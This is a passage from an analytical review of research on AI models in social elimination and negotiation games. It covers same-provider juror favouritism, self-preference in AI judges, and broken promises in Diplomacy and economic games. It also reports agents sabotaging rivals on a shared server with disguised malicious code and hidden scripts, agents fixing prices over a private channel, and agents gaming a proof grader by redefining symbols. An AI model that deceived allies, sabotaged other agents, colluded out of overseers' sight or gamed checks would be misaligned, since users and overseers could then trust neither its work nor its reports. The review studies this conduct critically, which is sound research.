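| All others | +3.8 points | −6.7 to 14.3 | 44.8% |

OpenAI's estimate is the only one that is clearly different from zero, but other companies' models may also have a preference. Google's estimate is above the overall average, but it is so imprecise that Google's models could have no preference or a stronger one than OpenAI's. Averaging the four rows below OpenAI's, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives about 5 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 9. This treats the rows as independent, which is only approximately true. The other companies' jurors therefore probably have some preference as a group, although the data can't show which companies it comes from.

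Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI finalists, but the intervals for Google and xAI don't support that claim. There is better evidence that OpenAI's preference is stronger than Anthropic's, because the gap between them is 12 points, about three times its standard error.

The 8.3-point average probably slightly overstates how much jurors favor models from their own provider. The comparison group, jurors from other providers, includes some from the rival finalist's provider, who may favor the rival. Based on the mix of models in the tournament, they would make up about one in six of that group. In that case, a juror from a finalist's own provider is only about 7 points more likely to support that finalist than a juror from neither finalist's provider is.

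A bigger worry is that the regression gives all of a company's models the same baseline, although GPT-5.5 is a far stronger finalist than o3-mini. If OpenAI jurors were more common in the games where GPT-5.5 reached the final, the estimate of favouritism would include some of GPT-5.5's strength. This could have happened, because GPT-5.5 joined the tournament near the end, after Murphy had removed some weak models and changed the mix of jurors. Comparing jurors within the same final would solve the problem, since they all choose between the same two players. The logs contain the data needed for this comparison.

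### What a friendly juror is worth

If five jurors vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either finalist, one juror's vote decides the result only when the other four split two against two, which happens 6 times in 16, or 37.5% of the time. Making that juror 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist therefore raises the finalist's chance of winning by about 3 points (0.375 × 8.3). With OpenAI's 15.7 points, the gain is about 6. Real jurors probably agree more often because they hear the same speeches, so even splits would be rarer and one juror's preference would affect the result less.

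Favouritism alone can't explain OpenAI's lead, because other companies' jurors also preferred OpenAI finalists, by about 61% to 39%. If five jurors from other companies voted independently at that rate, the OpenAI finalist would win about 70% of the time.

By a rough estimate, favouritism on the jury accounts for no more than 25 or 30 of the 132 wins that OpenAI's models had beyond what chance would predict. OpenAI's 11 models, out of 49, filled 21% of the seats, so they would have won about 214 games by chance. They won 346. At a 70% success rate, that limits them to at most about 500 finals against other companies' models. An OpenAI finalist would face about one OpenAI juror on average, and at these odds one such juror adds about 5 percentage points to its chance of winning.

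This calculation leaves out elimination votes, which outnumber jury votes five to one. Murphy didn't test them for favouritism. If players find speeches from their own company's models more convincing, they may also be less likely to vote those models out, which would help companies with several models in a game.

The number of models a company enters also affects the final. Mistral entered only one, so its model could never have a juror from the same company. An OpenAI finalist with three OpenAI jurors would win about 67% of the time if the other two jurors had no preference and the finalists were otherwise equal. Few games would produce such a jury, but a company could improve its results slightly by entering more models. Awuni and colleagues advise against letting one family dominate a panel that is judging its own members. Murphy could follow this advice by choosing each game's seven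 models from seven different providers. The tournament had twelve providers, which is enough, although models from providers with few entries would have to play more often.

### How jurors could prefer a company they can't see

A juror sees only the finalists' four-letter labels and what they have written. It might still favour a model from its own company because it recognises that model's style, finds the style more convincing without recognising it, or shares the model's idea of a good argument. The two models might also have become allies earlier in the game.

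Much of the relevant research concerns models judging their own text, but in Agent Island the same model never plays twice in a game, so a juror can favour only a different model from the same maker. Models are poor at recognising their own text, and recognising a related model's text should be at least as hard. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could identify which model had written a passage. Their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, and only four or five of the models ever named themselves. This may be partly because models were reluctant to name themselves, so a model could still respond to its own style without saying so.

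*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence on self-recognition as mixed. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could sometimes pick out their own text, and that this ability was correlated with a preference for it. But when Davidson and colleagues asked models to find their own answer, the models picked the one they thought was best. A model might therefore appear to recognise its own writing when it is only choosing the answer it prefers.

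### Familiar wording and shared standards

Familiar wording explains more of the preference. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge scored its own text, but judges from all four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 points (Llama) to 8.4 points (Gemma). The researchers also measured how well each judge could predict each answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On average, judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave those in other answers. Accounting for predictability cut the estimated family preference by 61%.

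This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing. Better quality doesn't seem to be the explanation, since allowing for two human experts' verdicts on a sample of the answers left the family preference almost unchanged. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning didn't explain it either, although it wouldn't pick up details such as headings and lists.

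In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested style more directly. They measured how much more often a model chose its own answers than a panel of other models chose them. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each comparison in the same style, either attractive or humorous, while keeping the content. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 with the attractive style, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with the humorous style. Wording evidently matters, but some preference remained, so the models may also have preferred the content of their own answers.

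The same researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations. Their self-preferences were then 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the makers' own versions. Shared training apparently gave the models more similar tastes. A company probably reuses much of its training data and many of its methods between models, so GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could agree about what makes a good speech without either recognising the other.

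An experiment on older models gives some reason for doubt. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to see whether the models also preferred their own text to other models' text. The average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with an interval of −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The analysis would have detected an advantage of 5 points 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't seem to favour each other's text either, but one pair of related models is too few to rule out a company preference.

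The models did share a preference for text written by AI models in general. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. A similar shared preference could explain why other companies' jurors tended to support OpenAI finalists.

Product descriptions leave little room for disagreement, because both writers work from the same facts. Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from elsewhere and one written by a model. Models favoured their own passages by an extra 14.8 points. But a model's own passage also contains the answer the model would have given anyway, so the result could reflect agreement with the content. The same could happen on an Agent Island jury, where a finalist argues in a final speech that a certain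 way of playing deserves to win, and a juror with similar training may already agree.

### Differences between companies

Recent commercial models show a similar preference outside the game. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, used three models that also played in Agent Island as judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All three were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from their own model family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model responded overall.

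Not every model family favours its own members. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on their own text. Eight favoured it, nine marked it down, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own text down the most. That fits the weak preference among Anthropic's jurors in Agent Island, but a model that marks down its own text won't necessarily mark down text from others in its family.

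Jurors in Agent Island seem to favour models from their own maker about as much as models do when marking ordinary answers, where there are no alliances to reward or defend. Żatuchin's survey of studies that exclude a model's judgments of itself puts the preference for related models at 3 to 12 points. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses an unusually strict method, subtracting both the human preference for a model's answers and the extra preference shown by six unrelated judges. In one pairing, a judge still favoured a related model, Llama 3 70B, by 5.2 points (2.6 to 7.8).

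### Alliances between relatives

Alliances could still contribute if related players tend to team up. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that related players don't tend to do so when names are hidden. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models into two voting games. In one, the agents had to agree on a leader. In the other, they voted to remove members one at a time, much as in Agent Island, but the group succeeded or failed together.

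The agents split into factions along family lines in every experiment where they could see one another's families, and in none where they couldn't. When the researchers gave agents false family names, the factions mostly followed those names. Labelling agents with colours instead of family names also produced factions. Models predicted messages from related models slightly better, but the difference was too small to explain the factions.

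This suggests that Murphy was right to hide the names, and that jurors would probably favour models from their own maker more if they could identify them. It also makes secret alliances between such models an unlikely explanation for the jury votes. The comparison is imperfect because these agents were small open models with no reason to compete. In Agent Island, two players from the same maker might become allies because they agree about how to play, without knowing that they share a maker. A researcher could check this in the logs by counting how often such players make pacts and testing whether jurors favour models from their own maker that were never their allies.

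### What collusion would look like

The regression result doesn't establish that jurors collude, or knowingly work together, for example by agreeing to help their own company's models win. Jurors who prefer a familiar kind of speech would produce the same result. Jurors also don't seem to vote as a disciplined bloc. By a rough calculation from the separate provider estimates, OpenAI jurors voted for the OpenAI finalist about three quarters of the time and for the other company's finalist about a quarter of the time.

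Rewriting the speeches could help find the cause of this preference, as well as test whether style explains GPT-5.5's lead. A model from a company with no finalist would put both speeches into the same neutral style without changing their content, and a researcher would then replay the jury vote from saved games. If jurors' preference for their own maker's models shrank, the original wording must have caused part of it. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the preference would shrink but not disappear. The researcher should also show jurors the speeches in both orders, because order can strongly affect judges' choices. Awuni and colleagues' judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

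New copies of the same jurors, which had not played in the game, could then read the speeches and a short, accurate summary of the game. If the remaining preference disappeared, it probably came from relationships during the game. If it persisted, the jurors and finalists probably shared standards of argument.

Rewriting the finalists' statements can't rule out collusion by itself, because it would also remove any secret signal hidden in the wording. The researcher would also need to ask jurors which finalist came from their own company. Jurors who guess no better than chance can't be deliberately favouring that company's model. If jurors could tell, and those who guessed correctly showed most of the preference, collusion would be more plausible. Establishing it would still require evidence of an arrangement, such as players using sidebars to ask who made each other, agreeing on a password,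 or repeatedly sparing a model from their own company when voting it out would have improved their own chances.

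## How often models betray allies in similar games

Murphy didn't count broken promises in Agent Island, but other researchers have tried to in similar games, with figures from 0% to 99%. The range is wide partly because they count different things and partly because the same model may keep its word in one game but not in another.

### Votes against a conversation partner

The game most like Agent Island is Elimination Game, which Lech Mazur released in February 2025, fifteen months before Murphy's paper, which doesn't cite it. As Mazur explains in *Elimination Game Benchmark*, eight models each make a public statement of up to 80 words, then rank the others as conversation partners. The software pairs them for three private exchanges, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words per message. Everyone then votes in secret, and the player with the most votes leaves. When two players remain, the eliminated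 players choose the winner.

Mazur measures "buddy betrayal", which is how often a model votes against a player it has talked to in private, whether or not it promised anything. In one of Mazur's sample messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tells another player that it has an alliance that doesn't include them. If Claude said this in a private exchange and then voted against that player, the vote would count as a betrayal even though Claude had been honest.

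The measure also makes successful players look worse, because a random vote is more likely to be against a partner when few players remain. A player with one partner per round that voted at random would vote against its partner in about 27% of rounds if it reached the final, compared with 14% if it was eliminated in the first round. Mazur's description doesn't specify whether partners from earlier rounds still count. If they do, the rate from random voting is even higher, because a player that lasts has usually talked to most of its remaining rivals.

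In March 2025, GPT-4.5 led Mazur's ranking with a skill score of 6.68. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 6.66 when it reasoned at length before answering, and two other Claude entries came third and fourth. Mazur published the betrayal rates only as bar charts. Readers of the charts that spring noticed that GPT-4.5 was among the models that betrayed their partners the least, while the Claude models betrayed theirs the most and were rarely betrayed. GPT-4.5's low rate is more impressive than it looks, because players that survive longer play more late rounds, when it is hard to spare a partner.

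These results are out of date. Mazur was still updating *Elimination Game* in January 2026, and newer models have replaced all those that led the rankings in March 2025.

Some votes against partners were clearly betrayals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called P8 its closest ally throughout one game, then wrote "I need to break our alliance now" because P8 would be too strong an opponent in the final rounds. Other players may have broken deals because they had lost track of the game. In several messages, players discussed plans to vote out others who had already left.

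Mazur also released the game logs, and the blog post *A Game of Bots* (2025) shows how easy it is to find frightening quotations in them. It recommends drawing 100 random messages and asking a chatbot to pick the three scariest. In one of its examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans to keep an alliance strong in private while appearing distant in public. That would deceive the other players without betraying the ally. A search for the scariest messages also can't show how common such plans are, the same weakness critics found in the early research on talking apes.

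### Promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate, often in private, then simultaneously issue orders to their armies and fleets. A player wins by taking 18 of the 34 supply centres. As in Agent Island, the rules don't enforce deals, and a player finds out that an ally has lied only after the orders are in.

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022, but it needed special training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets ordinary language models play, and uses it to benchmark 13 of them. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral Small, a small model.

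The researchers tracked promises for only four of the models, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, it kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy then checked whether France's next orders kept the promise. Breaking a promise indirectly or failing to act on it also counted as betrayal.

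On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. How often promises were broken depended more on the type of promise than on the model.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
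| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models understood which promises would restrict them most, and broke those. A simpler explanation is that promises to act are harder to keep. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally's unit requires a correctly written order for the right unit at the right time. In the benchmark games, the software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so a failed attempt to help an ally could count as a betrayal.

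A model's overall rate of broken promises also depends on the kinds of promises it makes. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were to join attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi and broken each type as often as it actually did, its overall rate would have been about 40%. By this calculation, the mix accounts for about a third of the gap between the two models.

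The judging is another weakness. Duffy and colleagues compared three versions of the judge on 50 messages, and the versions agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three versions were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so they may make the same mistakes. The paper reports no comparison with human readers.

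A pact in Agent Island not to vote against each other is most like a promise not to attack in Diplomacy, and the Diplomacy models broke between 19% and 49% of those promises. This range is only a rough guide, because a Diplomacy player can usually do something other than attack an ally, whereas an Agent Island player has to vote against somebody every round.

### Saboteurs under orders

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents work together, each with its own computer, internet access and memory. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (2026) describes a game in which its 12 agents had to build a role-playing video game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip a recognisable reference to an egg into the project unnoticed. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote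 out anyone they suspected.

The report describes six agents' turns as saboteur. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got an egg past their colleagues. Opus 4.6 noticed that its colleagues were scanning new code for egg-related words, so it drew the shape of an egg instead. The other four saboteurs failed, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which announced its plan in the group chat.

GPT-5.1 had the cleverer idea of writing the team's egg-scanning procedure itself, but it never carried out the sabotage. AI Village describes it both as having forgotten and as having lost its nerve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on its first turn, citing ethical reasons, though it also mentioned the risk that the others would vote it out. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Both went along with the game when they later got another turn.

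The report concludes that practice helps because both successful saboteurs succeeded on a second try, which is weak evidence for a general claim. Sonnet 4.5 had refused on an earlier turn, so it can't have learned much from practice that day, though it could have learned by watching others. Sonnet 4.6 also refused at first, and its colleagues caught it when it later took part. The dice also gave the agents unequal chances, and neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3.1 ever rolled a 1.

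During the game, DeepSeek V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to see the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of one of its scripts. The agents voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur. Because accusations can be false, counting them is not a good way to measure betrayal.

None of the saboteurs betrayed anyone by breaking a promise. They had a secret role and instructions to deceive, so their successes are evidence of their ability to do so. The refusals are better evidence of inclination, but they didn't last.

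### Whether breaking a promise pays

The two studies of broken announcements in economic games give less ambiguous numbers, because software can compare each announced move with the actual one. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* assigned the models their announcements, while Shi and colleagues let the models choose their own.

| Study | What counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | Voting against a private chat partner | GPT-4.5 near the lowest, Claude models highest | No promise is needed |
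| Duffy and colleagues | Not doing what a message promised | 35% to 51% by model | An AI judge decides, and mistakes may count |
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | Not making the announced move | 57% on average | The player didn't choose the promise |
| Shi and colleagues | Not making the announced move | 0% to 99% by model and game | Few options and no free conversation |
| AI Village | Carrying out a secret sabotage | Two of six saboteurs succeeded | Ordered to deceive, with few attempts |

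In one of these games, a player can gain by making a false promise. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, and an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner ends up with 3 points. If one diner promises to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, that diner gets 6.8 points and the others get 1.8 each. If all five order the expensive dish, they get only 2 points each.

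A player gains by breaking a promise only if the others act on it. Shi and colleagues had one Llama 4 Maverick play with four copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Llama tended to order cheap when the Claude copies announced that they would, but they ordered expensive. Llama averaged 0.02 points a round, and the Claude copies averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and remained after ten. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, because it saw all the others' promises first and so had more false ones to rely on.

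Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gained nothing from lying to each other. Both always ordered the expensive dish and got 2 points a round. In the first round nearly all of them said they would order the cheap dish, but within a few rounds they were all truthfully announcing expensive orders. Their honesty and their trust in each other rose, although their orders never changed.

A broken announcement may even help everyone. Llama players in an all-Llama group broke 98.4% of their announcements but still averaged 2.99 points, because they kept announcing expensive dishes and ordering cheap ones. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports that models broke their word 73% of the time on average when they could gain from it without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when their gain would hurt the group. Breaking a pact not to vote for each other is closer to the harmful kind, since it moves the partner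 one vote nearer to elimination.

It is unclear from the longer games whether betrayal helps a model win. In Elimination Game, three of the top four models were reportedly those that betrayed the most, while the other betrayed nearly the least. In Diplomacy, the two strongest players in the benchmark were Kimi K2, which broke the most promises of the four tracked models, and OpenAI's o3, which stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew.

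Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3 was doing worse because it was reluctant to take territory from friendly players. When they reran the games without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on a score based on survival, territory and early victory, a gap that luck would rarely produce. With negotiation, its lead had been only 0.65 points, which could easily be luck. This fits the idea that good relations hurt o3's score, but Kimi might also be the better negotiator, and nobody tracked whether o3 kept its promises.

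The jury should make betrayal riskier in Agent Island and Elimination Game than in Diplomacy. Mazur's summaries of jurors' reasons suggest that betrayal can lose a finalist votes. For instance, jurors voted against Llama 3.3 70B because they saw its play as more self-serving and cutthroat than the other finalist's. However, a juror may have disliked the finalist for other reasons and given this one because it sounded respectable. Also, the winner of Murphy's sample game had probably broken a promise to one of its jurors.

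### The model and the game

The share of announcements that models break often varies more between games than between models, so results from one game can give a misleading picture of a model's honesty. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diners' game, but only 15.3% in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its 1,000 announcements in the second game, but 61.9% in a game where one player must volunteer to bear a cost or everyone suffers.

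Models differ from one another within a single game, especially once they have seen some results. In the diners' game, groups of Claude players broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Groups of GPT-5.2 players broke more than 90% in every round. This difference doesn't show up in one-off games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, most of the nine models broke between 54% and 68% of their promises.

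Models can become less honest with experience. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round of the volunteering game and more than 30% from the fifth round on, apparently because it had learned that somebody else would volunteer. A single betrayal rate for a whole game of Agent Island could hide such a change.

The Diplomacy figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. Kimi K2 was the least likely of the four models to keep a promise not to attack, but Mistral Small was the least likely to keep a promise to join an attack. With only eight games per model, some of these differences may be luck. Shi and colleagues warn readers not to cite their rates as estimates of deception by AI systems in real use, and the same caution applies to the other studies.

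GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick also played in Agent Island, where they ranked second, sixth and 40th. Llama won one of its 34 games. It might have done poorly partly because it tends to trust announcements, which makes a player easy to vote out, but it is also a weaker model in general.

### How far prompts and rules decide the result

In January 2026, fernando yt, a writer on the forum LessWrong, tested four models on *So Long Sucker*, a four-player game that the mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. A player can't win without eventually betraying an ally, so a high betrayal rate would show only that the models had understood the rules.

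The rules of Elimination Game and Agent Island don't go that far, but they still affect the betrayal rate. Mazur also ran a version of Elimination Game with only public statements. Players in that version have no private partners, so the buddy betrayal rate would be zero for every model, even one that would betray a partner if it had one.

Instructions also matter. Under the rules in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, each model's goal was to maximise its final payout, and the prompt also required it to make a strategic decision to maximise its outcome. The model had no instruction to keep its word, and the promise had been assigned to it. The researchers expect that a model willing to break an assigned promise would also break its own, but a person might reasonably feel less bound by a promise somebody else made for them.

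Duffy and colleagues showed that prompt wording can strongly affect how aggressively a model plays. With the original prompt, 58.9% of Mistral Small's orders were to hold its position. After they rewrote the prompt in three steps, ending with lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", the share fell to 24.1%. Devstral Small, playing as France, won nine games out of ten with the most aggressive prompt, compared with three out of ten before. They didn't break down betrayals by prompt, so it isn't clear whether the more aggressive players also broke more promises, though more attacks on neighbours would presumably mean more broken non-aggression pacts.

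Another experiment told a model which persuasion tactic to use. The model played Turkey, which every other country saw as an enemy, and had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies both worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. Mistral Small played all the other countries, so this may be a weakness of that model. Still, the success of the apologies suggests that a player in trouble can win others over without lying.

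A prompt can even affect who wins. In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, an earlier *Survivor* experiment, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues used prompts to give six copies of GPT-4 different personalities, three charismatic and three aloof. The charismatic players won 82% of 17 games. The researchers didn't count betrayals, but their result makes it risky to attribute behaviour in such games to the model alone.

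Prompts also have limited control over what models do. When the AI Village told its saboteurs to sabotage, two of them refused at first. A useful experiment would give the same model the same saved game under several prompts: one telling it to win at any cost, one simply explaining the rules, and one asking it to keep its promises. If its betrayal rate barely changed, that would be evidence about the model itself, whereas a change from 10% to 80% would mean the rate depended mostly on the prompt.

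### Counting broken pacts in Agent Island

Murphy's public logs contain most of the data needed to count betrayals properly. A researcher could search the nearly 25,000 sidebars for promises and compare each with the votes that followed. This would be easier than in Diplomacy because each ballot names one player, so only the promises would need interpreting.

A workable definition is that a player breaks a pact when it votes against someone while its promise not to do so still applies. Researchers need to set rules for harder cases before they start counting.

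| Situation | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Two players talk but promise nothing | No pact |
| They agree on a target but say nothing about sparing each other | No non-vote pact |
| The pact covered one round and the vote comes later | Not broken |
| The pact has no stated end | Publish two rates: one treating it as lasting for one round, one treating it as lasting until somebody withdraws |
| The pact allows exceptions | Report separately, since a reader must judge whether an exception applied |
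| The player tells its partner before the vote that the pact is over | Not broken |
| The player has promised to spare every remaining rival | Broken, but report separately because any vote would break a promise |

Two people should independently label the promises in a few hundred sidebars. If an AI judge agreed well with them, it could then label the rest. Neither the people nor the AI should see how the players voted, because someone who knows that a player voted against its partner may read a vague friendly remark as a promise. The people would also catch errors that several copies of one AI judge might share.

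If betrayal is rare, small errors in identifying pacts can distort the measured rate. Suppose players break 10% of their real pacts, but the judge mislabels some friendly remarks as promises, so a fifth of the pacts it counts are false. If players vote against their partners in these false pacts 30% of the time, the measured betrayal rate would be 14%. The number of betrayals would be inflated by a larger proportion than the rate, because the judge would also have counted too many pacts.

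Each vote a player casts while bound by a promise would count as one test. The betrayal rate is the share of tests in which the player breaks the promise, and it should be reported separately for each round. If a model made promises covering three votes per game, 250 games would provide 750 tests. That is enough to measure a rate of 20% to within about 3 percentage points, or slightly less precisely because votes in the same game influence one another.

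It is better to compare betrayal rates with the votes of players without a pact than with random voting. Suppose 30% of players without a pact vote against a certain kind of player, while only 10% of that player's partners do. The promise probably kept some partners from voting against that player, but it can't explain the whole difference, because players are more likely to make promises to rivals they already like.

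The same data could show whether jurors punish betrayal. A finalist has usually voted against several jurors, including some it had promised not to vote against. If the jurors it betrayed were less likely to support it than the others it voted against, the broken promises must have lost it support beyond what the votes alone did. Researchers should compare jurors from the same final, who heard the same speeches, and account for the round in which each juror left.

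A count of this kind would measure betrayal but not deception. To measure deception in new games, researchers could borrow a method from Mirakhor (2026), whose benchmark, based on the social deduction game *Among Us*, covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. Its software asks players what they believe at fixed points during meetings. In Agent Island, researchers could privately ask each player, before and after every sidebar, whom it planned to vote against and who it thought would vote against it. A player that promised not to vote against its partner while planning to do so would be lying, and the lie would have worked if the partner then considered itself safer.

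## Whether behaviour in the game predicts behaviour at work

No published study appears to compare how models treat allies in an elimination game with how the same models behave at work. The closest study uses other games and measures work quality rather than betrayal. Working agents sometimes sabotage one another and break rules, but usually for reasons quite unlike a rule that somebody must leave each round.

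### What a prediction would need

Researchers would need to measure how often each model breaks pacts in the game and how often it does something comparable at work, such as taking over a shared server it had agreed to leave free. If the game predicts behaviour at work, the models that break the most pacts should also break the most agreements at work. An alarming transcript from each setting isn't enough, because most models might do both occasionally without the two rates being related. The game should also predict behaviour at work better than a general ability score does.

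Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, came closest to testing whether behaviour in a game predicts behaviour at work. They put 41 open models through six economic games about sharing and joint effort. They then formed teams of agents from the same models and had them analyse scientific data and write a report, with every team drawing on one computing budget. An AI judge scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

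Behaviour in one game predicted all three scores. In that game, ten players in two groups draw from a shared pool to improve their own contributions, and everyone fails if either group produces too little. Models that drew more from the pool wrote worse reports, even after the researchers adjusted for model size and three ability tests. For each standard deviation increase in the amount drawn, completeness was 0.23 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy was 0.02 lower.

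The other games gave less consistent results. Models that took more from a common resource wrote higher-quality reports, but those that took more in a version where players could punish one another wrote lower-quality reports. Kumar and colleagues think the difference reflects how models respond to punishment. It could also be a statistical artefact, since the two games are so similar that the regression may not separate their effects well. The analysis uses 3,473 experimental settings, but the game scores vary only between 41 models, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

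Still, the study gives some reason to think that games can reveal something about teamwork that ability tests miss. Running all six games took about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific project, so a game that predicted behaviour at work would save a lot of testing time. But the agents in this study shared a goal and had no rivals to betray, unlike the players in Agent Island.

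### Reasons to expect a weak link

Games predict human behaviour poorly. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared people's choices in experimental games with their own behaviour in the field and their reports of past behaviour. The games did "a poor job" of explaining either. Across earlier studies, the average correlation between games and field behaviour was 0.14, so the games accounted for about 2% of the variation.

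A language model's behaviour may not even carry over to a reworded version of the same game. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, described seven economic games in many ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a formula to a model's choices under some descriptions and used it to predict the model's choices under another. That formula often predicted worse than one fitted to the new description. Newer models may be more consistent, since most of the five tested were small or old, and DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, did better than the others. But moving from a game to a job changes the payoffs and the tools as well as the wording.

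A model's behaviour can also depend on the software around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested three models in the same four set-ups. On one measure of how the system interacts, one set-up raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 in all four. Two companies using the same model in different software might therefore see different behaviour.

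Some researchers who use games warn against drawing broader conclusions from how models play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has models play a simplified AI development race and labels their moves "safe" or "unsafe", but cautions that these labels don't measure a model's general safety or its fitness to work unsupervised.

### Three agents, one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the clearest example of working agents turning on one another. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to convert a Python program on a shared server into another language. Each copy was told to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

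Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 planned to give its sabotage script a harmless-sounding name so that the others wouldn't find it.

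In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. But Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, and Anthropic points out that more capable models can also use force more quickly.

Some of the peaceful endings resemble Agent Island more than the sabotage does. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle their dispute with a speed test. The agent working in the language Rust privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and worried about being caught. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for, so even a truce between agents can leave a user worse off.

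Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also played in Agent Island, but their ranks can't show whether the game predicts sabotage, because two models are too few and the ranking measures wins rather than sabotage. It is also unclear how often such conflicts happen in practice. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but didn't report how often that behaviour occurred.

The same post describes other groups of agents that worked together well. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum and goal searched for software vulnerabilities, built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. In a pricing game, agents each supposed to maximise their own profit used a private channel to agree on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic had results from both games and work, but didn't compare each model's conduct across the two.

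### Cheating among mathematicians

The 100 agents in Google DeepMind's experiment all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro but behaved very differently, which is a reason not to treat conduct as a fixed trait of a model. Clark describes in *Import AI 472* how the agents tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, some of them unsolved. They had a bulletin board, private messages and a library that published every accepted proof. DeepMind told them that their proofs must be genuine and that it would detect any attempt to get around the checking and give no credit for it.

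The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first hour. Then one discovered that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the automatic grader accepted the result. Other agents found the trick in the library, and within half an hour the group had used it to get the remaining 34 problems accepted.

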